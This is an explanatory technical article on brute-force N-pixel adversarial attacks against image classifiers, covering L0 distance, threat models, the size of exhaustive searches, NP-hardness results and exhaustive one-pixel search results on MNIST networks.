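# Brute-force N-pixel attacks as a test of claims of complete robustness

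## What does a claim of complete robustness say, and how can changed pixels test it?

An N-pixel attack tests an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows. The attacker can change at most N pixels of the picture, each to any colour, and looks for a change that turns the program's answer from right to wrong. Researchers mostly call these few-pixel, sparse or L0 attacks, and often write the limit as k. They are a way of finding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a machine-learning system make a mistake.

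For more than a decade, researchers have proposed defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers have broken most of them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites a review of thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020, all of which were broken by attacks designed specifically for them, and concludes that no defence so far combines provable guarantees with scalability and practical robustness. Changing a few pixels is about the simplest way to test a claim that a classifier is completely robust, though how much the test can show depends on exactly what was claimed.

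### One picture and its margin

Take a photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. It has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A classifier turns these 3,072 numbers into ten scores, one per class, and answers with the class that scores highest. Suppose "frog" gets 5.0, "cat" gets 3.2 and the other eight classes get less. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 1.8. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$ and scores $f_j(x)$,

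$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

An attack succeeds when the altered picture's margin falls below zero, the criterion used in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a paper on few-pixel attacks. If whitening one pixel on the frog's back lowers the "frog" score to 4.1 and raises the "cat" score to 4.4, the margin is −0.3 and the altered picture is an adversarial example.

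Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an altered image that stays close to the original under some chosen distance and that the classifier assigns to a class other than the true one. This definition assumes that the alteration leaves the true class unchanged. But repainting all 1,024 pixels can turn an image of a frog into an image of a truck, and a classifier that then answers "truck" is correct. Nobody would dispute the true class after one pixel was turned white, but people might after several hundred were.

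### Counting pixels and counting channels

An image of V pixels with C colour channels is a table of V × C numbers; for the frog, V is 1,024 and C is 3. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, measure the distance between two such images by going through the pixels and adding one for each pixel in which at least one channel differs:

$$d_0(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{V} \; \max_{j=1,\dots,C} \mathbf{1}[x_{ij} \neq x'_{ij}].$$

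The bracket equals 1 when an entry has changed and 0 otherwise, and taking the maximum counts each changed pixel once, no matter how many of its channels changed. The resulting count is the L0 distance in pixels. The L0 ball of radius N around $x$ is the set of all valid images at an L0 distance of N or less. It contains the frog picture and every picture an N-pixel attacker can make from it.

Many attacks count channel entries instead, which replaces the maximum in the formula with a sum. Turning a mid-grey pixel pure red then counts as three changes, because the red, green and blue values all change. The number of changed entries is at least the number of changed pixels and at most C times that number. So a classifier that withstands every change of 24 pixels also withstands every change of 24 entries, but one that withstands every change of 24 entries in a colour image is only guaranteed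 to withstand changes of up to 8 pixels. In greyscale images the two counts are the same.

Results can differ greatly depending on whether the budget counts pixels or entries. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, attacked two defended CIFAR-10 networks with a random search, once with a budget of 24 pixels and once with 24 entries. The first network, trained to resist changes of small Euclidean length, misclassified 85.7% of the test images under the pixel budget and 63.4% under the entry budget. The second, trained to resist changes with a small summed size, misclassified 81.0% and 38.3%. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, argue for the pixel as the unit, since an image is a two-dimensional array of pixels and a change in any channel alters one place in it. They also list several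 well-known sparse attacks that work only on single entries, so older figures need to be read with care.

Most defences have aimed at a different limit, called the L∞ or max-norm limit, which allows every pixel to change but none by more than a fixed amount. For MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, the usual amount is 0.3, as Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. A black pixel at 0.0 may brighten to 0.3, and a white one at 1.0 may darken to 0.7. Neither limit includes the other. Turning one black pixel white changes only one pixel but breaks the 0.3 limit, while brightening a whole dark background by 0.1 stays within the 0.3 limit but changes hundreds of pixels.

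### Three claims that share a name

"Completely robust" may refer to a single picture and a stated budget. For the frog picture and a budget of N pixels, it means that no image in the L0 ball of radius N around the picture gets a wrong answer, so one misclassified image from the ball refutes the claim. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) calls a pixel critical if changing it alone can cause a wrong answer. The claim holds at N = 1 exactly when the picture has no critical pixel, but it may still fail at N = 2. Suppose the frog's margin is 1.8 and no change to a single pixel lowers it by more than 1.0. No pixel is critical, but two changes that each lower the margin by 1.0 can together bring it to −0.2. A failure at two pixels also refutes the claim for every larger budget, because the larger balls contain the smaller ones, but it doesn't refute the one-pixel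 claim.

A wider claim covers every image of a test set at a stated N. One bad change to one test image refutes it, and strictly speaking, so does an unchanged test image that the classifier gets wrong. Hardly any classifier is right on every test image, so researchers usually report robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that the attacks tried have failed to break. To refute a claim of 90% robust accuracy, an attacker has to break enough images to push the share below 90%. The reported share is an upper bound on the true one, because a stronger attack might break more images.

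*Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) sets out test-set claims of this sort at four levels, 1, 3, 5 and 10 pixels, and labels a classifier "pixel-safe" at a level when the attack never succeeds there. The label falls short of a proof because the attack is a heuristic search that tries only some of the permitted images, so a classifier could earn the label even if untried images would fool it. Even proofs of robustness generally cover only a specific list of images, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, and give no assurance about other images, which is what people actually care about.

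The broadest claim is that no small change of any kind causes an error. An N-pixel attack can refute this claim but cannot prove it, even by checking every permitted picture, because some small changes alter more than N pixels. For example, shifting the frog one pixel to the left changes most of the numbers in the picture, so the shifted picture lies outside the L0 ball for any modest N.

This claim is hard to test unless "small" is defined. Carlini and colleagues observe that without stated limits, a defence is often either impossible to refute, because the defender can dismiss each counterexample as too large a change, or trivial to refute, because the critic can substitute a different picture. A defender might say that a white pixel on a green frog is plainly visible and so not small. Croce and colleagues describe few-pixel changes as visible but without effect on the meaning of the image,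 and Croce and Hein compare them to failed pixels, a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. For a claim about correct answers, meaning seems a better standard than visibility. If everybody still calls the picture a frog, "cat" is a wrong answer. This argument is strong for a handful of pixels but gets weaker as N grows.

All three claims are universal, so they are subject to the asymmetry that Athalye and colleagues describe: an attacker needs to show only one attack that works, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. A single counterexample disproves a claim, and anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the classifier on the picture. A search that finds no counterexample proves the claim only if it covered every permitted image.

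### Holding a defence to its own limits

Security researchers call the stated limits a threat model. It specifies what the attacker wants, knows, and may change. An attacker may want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). Any wrong answer within the stated limits is enough to refute a claim of complete robustness.

A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, the numbers fixed in training. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the scores, or in stricter versions just the winning class. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker fully knows how the defence works, following a long-standing principle of cryptography. The attacker's knowledge affects how soon they find a misclassified picture in the L0 ball, but not whether one exists.

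A randomised defence can give different answers for the same image on different runs, so one query isn't enough to decide whether the image breaks it. For two such defences, Athalye and colleagues also applied a stricter criterion, counting an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

Carlini and colleagues say that an attack breaks a defence only if the attacker's changes stay within the defence's stated limits. They consider results from outside those limits useful research, because such results may reveal that a defence is of little practical use, but the defence's claims do not cover them.

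The best-known defence of the period illustrates this rule. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples made during training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports an accuracy above 89% on MNIST against the strongest attacks in its test suite, which could change each pixel by at most 0.3. Schott, Rauber and colleagues tested the same network in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). It kept 88% accuracy under all their attacks combined when every pixel could change by up to 0.3, but 0% when the attacker could change 12 of the 784 pixels by any amount. For half of the images, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to make it misclassify. An ordinary undefended network did better, with a median of nine pixels and 19% accuracy at twelve. These medians come from a heuristic search,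 so the true minimum number of pixels may be lower.

Under the 2019 rule, the few-pixel failures do not refute the defence, because it was only claimed to work against changes of up to 0.3, and accuracy held up within that limit. They do refute the broader impression that the network had become robust on MNIST in general, which the original paper encouraged with its looser phrase "a wide range of adversarial attacks". In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) had already exceeded the 0.3 limit on purpose and found adversarial examples that still looked little different from the originals. They took this as a reason to doubt the max-norm as the only measure of visible change. Madry and his co-author Dimitris Tsipras helped write the 2019 rule, as did Jonas Rauber and Wieland Brendel, who had helped to find the few-pixel failures.

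The rule applies even when attackers break it by accident. Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr evaluated a defence named "Ensemble everything everywhere", but a bug in their code produced changes ten times larger than the defence allowed. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024), the corrected version, reports new results within the limit, where the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 still dropped from 62% to 11%.

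The rule does not protect a defence whose makers claim general robustness. They have stated no limit that excludes a few large changes, so a successful attack that changes a few pixels and leaves the frog recognisable counts fully against their claim.

### Following gradients and trying images

Most strong attacks use the gradient of the margin instead of trying images one after another. The gradient lists, for each entry of the image, how fast the margin would rise or fall if that entry increased slightly. With white-box access, a computer obtains the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. In projected gradient descent, the attacker moves the image a short step in the direction that lowers the margin, moves it back into the permitted set if it has left, then computes a new gradient and repeats. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 such steps, as needed.

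A gradient-based attack fails when the gradient is close to zero, points the wrong way or is too noisy to be useful. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the name gradient masking for defences that have this effect, and warned that an attacker can find the sensitive directions by other means, for instance by training a substitute network and attacking that. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) adds that gradient masking can be unintentional. In every such case, some allowed changes to the input would still produce a wrong answer, but the attack does not find them.

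Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, masks gradients by replacing each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, as does every other value above 0.6 and up to 0.7. Changes within that range don't affect the network's output, so the slope is zero and an attacker who relies on it learns nothing about what happens at 0.71. The defence's own test attack left a network with this encoding at 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients, kept the real encoding to compute answers, and reduced the accuracy to 0% within the same limit. Seven of the nine defences in their study relied on some form of masked gradients.

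Even without masking, the gradient may be a poor guide for N-pixel attacks, because it describes the effect of small changes and these attacks can change a pixel by a large amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error. Let $g$ be the part of the gradient that belongs to one pixel, $v$ the change to that pixel, and λ the fastest rate at which $g$ can change. The predicted change in the margin is $g \cdot v$, with an error of at most $\lambda \lVert v \rVert^2 / 2$. Each of the C channels can change by up to 1, so $\lVert v \rVert^2$ can reach C and the bound can reach λC/2. If each channel could change by only 0.031, a common limit for small changes on CIFAR-10, the bound would be about a thousand times smaller.

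Measurements in the same paper are consistent with this. On nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and true effect of adding a changed pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28, and on two networks trained specifically against sparse attacks, it was negative.

Trying images directly avoids the problem of gradient masking, because the attacker only changes some pixels, runs the classifier and looks at the answer, without using gradients. Carlini and colleagues make this point about rotating and shifting a picture, which can be tested by brute force. The same reasoning applies to changing pixels, but it holds fully only when the attacker tries every permitted image, which requires only the classifier's winning class. A search that uses the classifier's scores to decide what to try next can still fail if a defence rounds or flattens them.

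"Brute force" has two meanings in this literature. Carlini and colleagues use it in one place for enumerating all the permitted changes and in another for sampling them at random, and Athalye and colleagues use it for drawing 100,000 or more random points. It is clearer to call the first method exhaustive search and the second random sampling, because finding no failure means something different in each case. If a classifier fails on one permitted image in a billion, a million random samples have a chance of just under 0.1% of including a failure. Exhaustive search is certain to find any failure that exists, so finding none proves the claim for that original image and that budget. As N rises, however, the number of images soon becomes too large for any computer to check.

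## How many images must be tried as N grows?

An exhaustive search runs the classifier on every image in the L0 ball except the original, so its running time depends on how many images the ball contains. Suppose an image has V pixels with C colour channels each, and every channel can take q values. In ordinary 8-bit files q is 256, so a greyscale pixel has 256 possible values and a colour pixel has 256³ = 16,777,216.

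### Counting the images

To make an image that differs from the original in exactly j pixels, an attacker first picks the j pixels. There are $\binom{V}{j}$ ways to do this, the number of different sets of j pixels among V. Each of these pixels then needs a new value. A pixel has $q^C$ possible values and already holds one of them, which leaves $q^C - 1$. Since the attacker can choose each pixel's value independently, the counts multiply, and adding up the results for every j from 1 to N gives the total:

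$$T(N) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \binom{V}{j} \left(q^C - 1\right)^j.$$

In a strip of three pixels, each black or white, there are three ways to change one pixel, three ways to change two and one way to change all three. Together with the original, these make up all eight possible strips.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and each can be changed to 255 other values, so there are 784 × 255 = 199,920 images to try at N = 1. At N = 2 there are 306,936 pairs of pixels and 255² = 65,025 ways to change each pair, or about 20 billion images. The table lists the totals for three common formats and the time a full search would take at an assumed million images a second.

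| 8-bit image | N | Sets of N pixels | New values per set | Images to try | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 greyscale | 1 | 784 | 255 | 199,920 | 0.2 seconds |
| 28 × 28 greyscale | 2 | 306,936 | 65,025 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 5.5 hours |
| 28 × 28 greyscale | 3 | 8.0 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 42 years |
| 28 × 28 greyscale | 5 | 2.4 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 83 billion years |
| 32 × 32 colour | 1 | 1,024 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 hours |
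| 32 × 32 colour | 2 | 523,776 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 4.7 million years |
| 224 × 224 colour | 1 | 50,176 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 8.4 × 10¹¹ | 9.7 days |
| 224 × 224 colour | 2 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 11 billion years |

The total grows with N because there are more sets of pixels and more ways to recolour each set. In greyscale, the two contribute about equally. At N = 5, a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of pixels, and each set has about 1.1 × 10¹² recolourings. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the first of these figures as the size of the problem. In colour, the recolourings contribute far more. A CIFAR-10 picture has only about half a million pairs of pixels, but each pair has about 280 trillion recolourings. Going from one pixel to two therefore multiplies the number of images by about 100,000 for an MNIST digit and by about 8.6 billion for a CIFAR-10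 picture.

Adding computers helps only when the search is already close to feasible. A thousand machines would cut the three-pixel search of one digit from 42 years to about 15 days, but the five-pixel search would still take 83 million years. These times are for a single image. Checking a claim about all 10,000 MNIST test images at N = 2 would take one machine more than six years. At N = 1 the full search is practical, and researchers have run exhaustive searches of single pixels.

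The times in the table are for trying every image, which is necessary only when a picture has no failures. Refuting a claim of robustness can be much faster. If one image in a million in the five-pixel ball gets a wrong answer, an attacker who tries images in random order needs about a million tries on average, which takes one second.

### Trying only the extreme values

An obvious way to reduce the total is to try fewer values, since they account for so much of it. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) call brute force optimal but infeasible, and reduce it in this way. Their main setting allows every pixel to change by up to a small fixed amount, and they try only the largest permitted step up or down in each channel. They justify this with 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, in which 70.43% of the changes were at the limit. That is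 decent support for a search method, but almost 30% of the changes were smaller, and the measurement concerns small changes spread over a picture.

In an N-pixel attack, the extremes of each channel are 0 and 1. A colour pixel then has 2³ = 8 extreme values: black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow. The random search Sparse-RS draws its new colours from these eight, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains. Trying all eight at every pixel of a 32 × 32 picture takes 8,192 images. At N = 2 the total is

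$$1{,}024 \times 8 + 523{,}776 \times 8^2 \approx 3.4 \times 10^7,$$

which takes 34 seconds at a million images a second, where the full search would take 4.7 million years. But the number of pixel sets is unchanged, so the total still climbs quickly. The same search takes about 25 hours at N = 3 and about 9,600 years at N = 5.

For a linear classifier this shortcut loses nothing. Let $h(x)$ be the score of the correct class minus the score of one rival class, and suppose it is a weighted sum of the image's entries plus a constant:

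$$h(x) = b + \sum_{v=1}^{V}\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_{vc}\,x_{vc}.$$

To lower $h$ as far as possible, an attacker sets an entry to 0 if its weight is positive and to 1 if its weight is negative. Any value in between lowers $h$ by less, or at best by the same amount when the weight is zero. The most that pixel v can take away from $h$ is therefore

$$D_v = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \max\bigl(w_{vc}\,x_{vc},\; -w_{vc}(1 - x_{vc})\bigr).$$

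This number is never negative and doesn't depend on what happens to the other pixels. Changing a set of pixels can lower $h$ by at most the sum of their $D_v$, and for a set of N pixels, that sum is largest when they are the N pixels with the largest $D_v$. So the attacker only has to compute $D_v$ for every pixel and sort the list.

For example, suppose "frog" leads "cat" by 1.5 and the two largest contributions are 0.9 and 0.7. Changing one pixel can reduce the lead to 0.6, and changing two can reduce it to −0.1, so this picture withstands any change to one pixel but not every change to two. With ten classes, the attacker repeats the calculation for each of the nine rivals, and the picture is safe if all nine leads stay positive. This covers every permitted value without trying any images. Deng and colleagues extend the rule to nonlinear networks by applying it to linear bounds on the margin.

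Networks in general give no such guarantee. Most of the ones in this literature consist of ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs are enough to compute an absolute value, because $|t| = \max(0, t) + \max(0, -t)$. Take a picture with two greyscale pixels, a and b, and a small network whose margin is

$$m(a, b) = |a - 0.5| + |b - 0.5| - 0.2.$$

If the original has a = 1 and b = 0, its margin is 0.8. Two pixels can be set to black or white in four ways, and all four have a margin of exactly 0.8, so a search of extreme values finds no failure. But if both pixels are mid-grey, the margin is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. Failures occupy 8% of all the value pairs, so an attacker who picked grey levels at random would probably find one within ten tries. For a nonlinear classifier, a search limited to extreme values is therefore heuristic, even when it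 covers every set of N pixels.

### Values between the stored levels

The counts in the table assume 256 levels per channel. An 8-bit file can store no other levels, so searching all 256 is complete if the claim concerns only pictures stored that way. But the network accepts real numbers, and many attacks give it values that no 8-bit file can hold. If the claim covers every real value from 0 to 1, even the one-pixel ball contains infinitely many images, so nobody can try them all.

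A failure can lie between two neighbouring levels. Suppose the margin depends on one pixel a as

$$m(a) = 1{,}000 \cdot \left|a - \tfrac{100.5}{255}\right| - 1.$$

The margin dips to −1 at a ≈ 0.3941, but all 256 stored levels pass. At levels 100 and 101, the closest to the dip, the margin is about 0.96. Whether the failure at 0.3941 refutes the claim depends on the threat model. An attacker who can only upload a file can't use that value, because saving the picture rounds it to level 100 or 101.

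To extend the result of a grid search to all real values, one needs a limit on how fast the margin can change. Say that it changes by at most K for each unit of Euclidean distance, and that the grid values are a step s apart. Each changed channel is then within s/2 of a grid value, so the lowest margin anywhere in the ball is at least

$$\min_{\text{grid}} m \;-\; K \cdot \frac{s}{2}\sqrt{NC}.$$

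If this number is positive, the grid search also proves robustness for real-valued images. For one greyscale pixel and K = 20, the allowance is about 0.04 with 8-bit levels but 2.5 with a step of 0.25, so the coarser grid proves robustness only if its lowest margin is above 2.5. In the example with the dip, K is 1,000 and the allowance is about 1.96, so the formula correctly gives no guarantee.

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, proved a bound of this kind and used a coarse grid to search larger sets of pixels. With a step of 0.25, or four values per pixel, they searched all pairs of pixels in 2,400 MNIST images of 28 × 28, which took about 4.9 million images per original instead of 20 billion. They also searched all triples in 5,300 images shrunk to 14 × 14, at about 79 million images each. They present the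 resulting lower bounds as guarantees against any change to that many pixels, but their theorem supports this only up to the allowance for the gaps in the grid.

The method can also miss misclassified images for a reason that a finer grid wouldn't fix. It checks only the grid image that lowers the correct class's confidence the most, and the classifier may get that image right but another one wrong. For example, if the correct class is "frog", an image with confidences of 0.40 for "frog" and 0.30 each for "cat" and "dog" is classified correctly, while an image with 0.45 for "frog" and 0.55 for "cat" is not. Searching for the lowest margin (the correct class's confidence minus the highest confidence in any other class) avoids this problem.

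In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in general terms to methods that replace a continuous neighbourhood with a finite set of points. They note that a finding of no failure then depends on the assumption that the points represent the neighbourhood correctly. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, analyses whole ranges of real values, so it leaves no gaps between points.

### Pixels that do harm only together

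The number of images also grows because there are more pixel sets to try. For a linear classifier, the attacker could avoid this growth by ranking the pixels one at a time. A similar search on other networks may miss the most harmful set, but it takes far fewer tests. The attacker tests all 784 pixels singly, keeps the most harmful one, then looks for the best pixel to add. Each step takes a few hundred tests, while testing all pairs takes hundreds of thousands.

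The trouble is that a network can respond to combinations. Take a picture in which pixels a, b and c are all black (0), and a network with the margin

$$m = 1 + a + b - 0.4c - 4\max(0,\; a + b - 1).$$

The original image has a margin of 1. Turning either pixel a or pixel b white raises the margin to 2, but turning both white lowers it to −1. Pixel c is the only one that lowers the margin when changed alone, and it lowers it to 0.6.

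An attacker with a budget of two pixels who picks them one by one will take c first. Changing a or b as well would then raise the margin, so the attacker stops at a margin of 0.6 and reports no failure, although changing a and b together would have succeeded. Ranking the pixels by the gradient at the original picture also puts c as the best pixel to change and a and b as the worst.

Wang and colleagues prove that their pixel-by-pixel search reaches what they call a coordinate-wise optimum, an image that no change to a single pixel would improve. The attacker in the example has reached such an image. Wang and colleagues also report that repeated passes come close to the best possible result in practice. That may well be true of the networks they attacked, but this observation doesn't guarantee the same result for other networks.

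The same thing can happen with any number of pixels. If N pixels start out black, the margin

$$m = 1 - 2\max\bigl(0,\; a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N - (N - 1)\bigr)$$

stays at 1 as long as one of them is still black, however the attacker recolours the rest. It falls to −1 when all N are white. A complete search of every smaller budget would find nothing, and the scores would give no hint of which pixels belong to the harmful set. Nothing suggests that ordinary training often produces networks like this. Still, one ReLU is enough to build it, so a proof that applies to all networks has to allow for it.

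### How hard the problem is in the worst case

The numbers in the table are for trying every image, and a cleverer method might avoid most of that work. Ruan and colleagues state that computing the smallest harmful number of pixels is NP-hard, but they only add up the computation needed for a grid search, which doesn't rule out a faster method. A proof of NP-hardness has to show that a fast method for this problem could also be used to quickly solve another problem that computer scientists already consider hard.

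Katz and colleagues set out to show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given ReLU network has any input within stated linear limits that produces an output within stated linear limits. For problems in the class NP, anyone can check a correct "yes" quickly if given suitable evidence. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

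The argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The construction turns each variable into an input of the network, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The network computes "not r" as 1 − r. For a condition with three terms it computes

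$$y = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (t_1 + t_2 + t_3)\bigr),$$

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Adding up the y values of n conditions gives n only if every condition holds. So an input with an output of n exists exactly when the 3-SAT instance has a solution, and anyone who could always answer the question about networks quickly could solve 3-SAT quickly.

This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, or very close to it, and the original proof did not ensure that. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed that the part of the network meant to exclude values between 0 and 1 accepts all of them. They replaced it with one that computes $|x - 0.5| - 0.5$, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that every "yes" answer has evidence short enough to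 check quickly. A real-valued input might need too many digits to write down, so they used a list of the active ReLUs as the evidence instead. With that list fixed, the network is linear and a standard method finishes the check. The theorem still holds, and they proved that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

This difficulty also applies to N-pixel attacks if N can be as large as the image. When N equals V, the L0 ball contains every possible picture, and a single margin can encode the whole 3-SAT instance, with a large penalty for pixels that are neither black nor white. The result implies much less for a small fixed N. The number of 8-bit images then grows roughly as the Nth power of the number of pixels, so trying them all takes polynomial time, which complexity theory counts as fast, although 2.6 × 10²⁴ images are too many to try in practice.

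Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, work out how the running time depends on the number of free inputs when pixels take real values. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one, so a program can check the regions one by one. With d free inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer, the number of regions is at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$. Freeing one colour pixel of a network with two hidden layers of 100 units gives d = 3, ℓ = 3 and a bound of around 10¹² regions. Freeing two pixels raises the bound to around 10²⁴, and the program has to repeat the check for every pair of pixels. Froese and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better on all networks, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case (the Exponential Time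 Hypothesis).

These results all concern worst-case networks, and a particular network and picture may be easy. If every ReLU stays on the same side of zero throughout the ball, the network is linear there, and sorting the contributions is enough to decide whether an attack exists. More generally, Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit.

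Katz and colleagues found practical cases far easier than the worst case. They tested Reluplex on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Treating each ReLU as either active or inactive gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations per network. Reluplex proved one safety property for 41 of the networks with about 1.5 million case splits in total, and ran out of time on the other four. Deciding about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others. These results don't carry over to images, since even an MNIST digit has 784 inputs, but they show that a worst-case count can far exceed the work needed. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) explains that image verifiers can also check fewer pixel sets, because a proof for a large set of pixels covers every smaller set inside it.

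Worst-case hardness also does not protect a classifier from attack. Even if it is very hard in general to prove a network safe against five-pixel changes, the network can still misclassify a particular image of a frog after the first change an attacker tries.

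## What do searches of a single pixel find?

For one greyscale pixel, the full search is short enough to run on a whole test set. Nam and Kil (2023), in *AESOP*, ran it on all 10,000 MNIST test digits for three convolutional networks, whose layers slide small grids of weights across the picture. The networks misclassified only 0.22% to 0.33% of the unaltered digits. Colour pictures have too many one-pixel variants to search this way, so most other one-pixel results come from heuristic searches, and their failure rates are harder to interpret.

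### Every one-pixel change to 10,000 digits

The algorithm first runs the network on the original digit and stores the answer. It then changes one pixel at a time, setting each of the 28 × 28 pixels to each of the 256 brightness levels, and runs the network on every resulting picture. Whenever the answer differs from the stored one, it records the pixel and the level. The 200,704 runs don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle many at once.

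| Network | Convolutional layers | Errors on unaltered digits | Digits whose answer one pixel can change | Time per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | ten, with 3 × 3 grids | 0.22% | 2.16% | 18.3 seconds |
| f2 | five, with 5 × 5 grids | 0.27% | 1.02% | 15.6 seconds |
| f3 | four, with 7 × 7 grids | 0.33% | 0.96% | 15.0 seconds |

The algorithm searches for any change in a network's answer without checking the true label, and Nam and Kil do not mention leaving out digits that the network already misclassified. The 216 digits behind the 2.16% may therefore include some of the 22 that f1 got wrong from the start, where changing a pixel might even correct the answer. At least 194 of the 216 must be correct answers that became wrong. This puts the robust accuracy of f1 against one-pixel changes between 97.62% and 97.84%. The same calculation gives 98.71% to 98.98% for f2 and 98.71% to 99.04%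 for f3. No stronger one-pixel attack could lower these figures, as long as pixels can take only the 256 stored levels.

The experiment shows that none of these networks withstands every one-pixel change on the MNIST test set. It also proves that for 9,784 of the 10,000 digits, no change of one pixel to a stored level alters f1's answer, a kind of result that few attack papers can offer.

The network with the best test accuracy also had the most vulnerable digits, so choosing by accuracy would have selected the least robust of the three. Its one-pixel rate was about ten times its ordinary error rate, compared with about three times for f3. The cause is unclear because there are only three networks and they differ in both depth and grid size.

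### Critical pixels come in runs

Because the search recorded every change that worked, Nam and Kil could also map the critical pixels. Of the 3,949 in their tables, only 5.5% had no critical neighbour in the same row or column, and 39% belonged to runs of six or more. The brightness levels that worked were also clustered, with at least ten in a row changing the answer at about 95% of the critical pixels. The outermost ring of the picture, which holds 14% of all pixels, contained only 1.8% of the critical ones.

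Nam and Kil explain the runs of levels by a threshold. For example, if the network classifies a 7 as a 9 once a certain pixel is brighter than level 180, every level from 181 to 255 works. They attribute the runs of pixels to the convolutional layers. A unit in such a layer computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the picture, so two adjacent pixels feed mostly the same units.

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, found similar clustering in colour pictures. They collected single-pixel changes that had fooled two CIFAR-10 networks and moved each change to another pixel in the same picture. The change still worked at a randomly chosen adjacent pixel in 33.1% of cases on LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and in 31.3% on ResNet, a much deeper one. It worked at a random pixel anywhere in the picture in 4.9% and 3.1% of cases, respectively.

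Vargas and Su conclude that the weak spots are patches, not single pixels. The clustering is clear, but about two thirds of the moves to an adjacent pixel failed, so a critical pixel's neighbours usually cannot replace it. It is less certain that convolution is the cause, because neither pair of researchers made the obvious comparison with a network that has no convolutional layers.

Vargas and Su also traced how changing one pixel can affect the final answer. Layer by layer, they subtracted the network's internal signals for the original picture from those for the altered one. In ResNet, the difference began at one spot and spread. In one example, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Many changes that left the answer the same spread just as far. One of them lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, so counting only changed answers can miss how close the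 network came to an error.

The runs allow a much quicker search, because trying every tenth brightness level is certain to hit any run of ten or more. Nam and Kil wrote a second version of their program that lets the user set how many rows, columns and levels to skip and how much of the border to ignore. When set to try every tenth level and ignore the outermost ring of pixels, it tests about 17,600 pictures per digit. On f1 this found 214 of the 216 vulnerable digits, or 99.1%, in 1.69 seconds per digit instead of 18.31. It found 100 of 102 on f2 and 93 of 96 on f3. These shares are higher than 95%, probably because many digits have several critical pixels and the search needs to find only one.

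Skipping positions worked less well. From the lengths of the runs, Nam and Kil estimated that a search of every second row and every second column would find 94.53% of the attacks. When they also tested only every tenth level, the search found 77.3% of the vulnerable digits on f1. They seem to have overlooked that a horizontal run can lie entirely in a skipped row.

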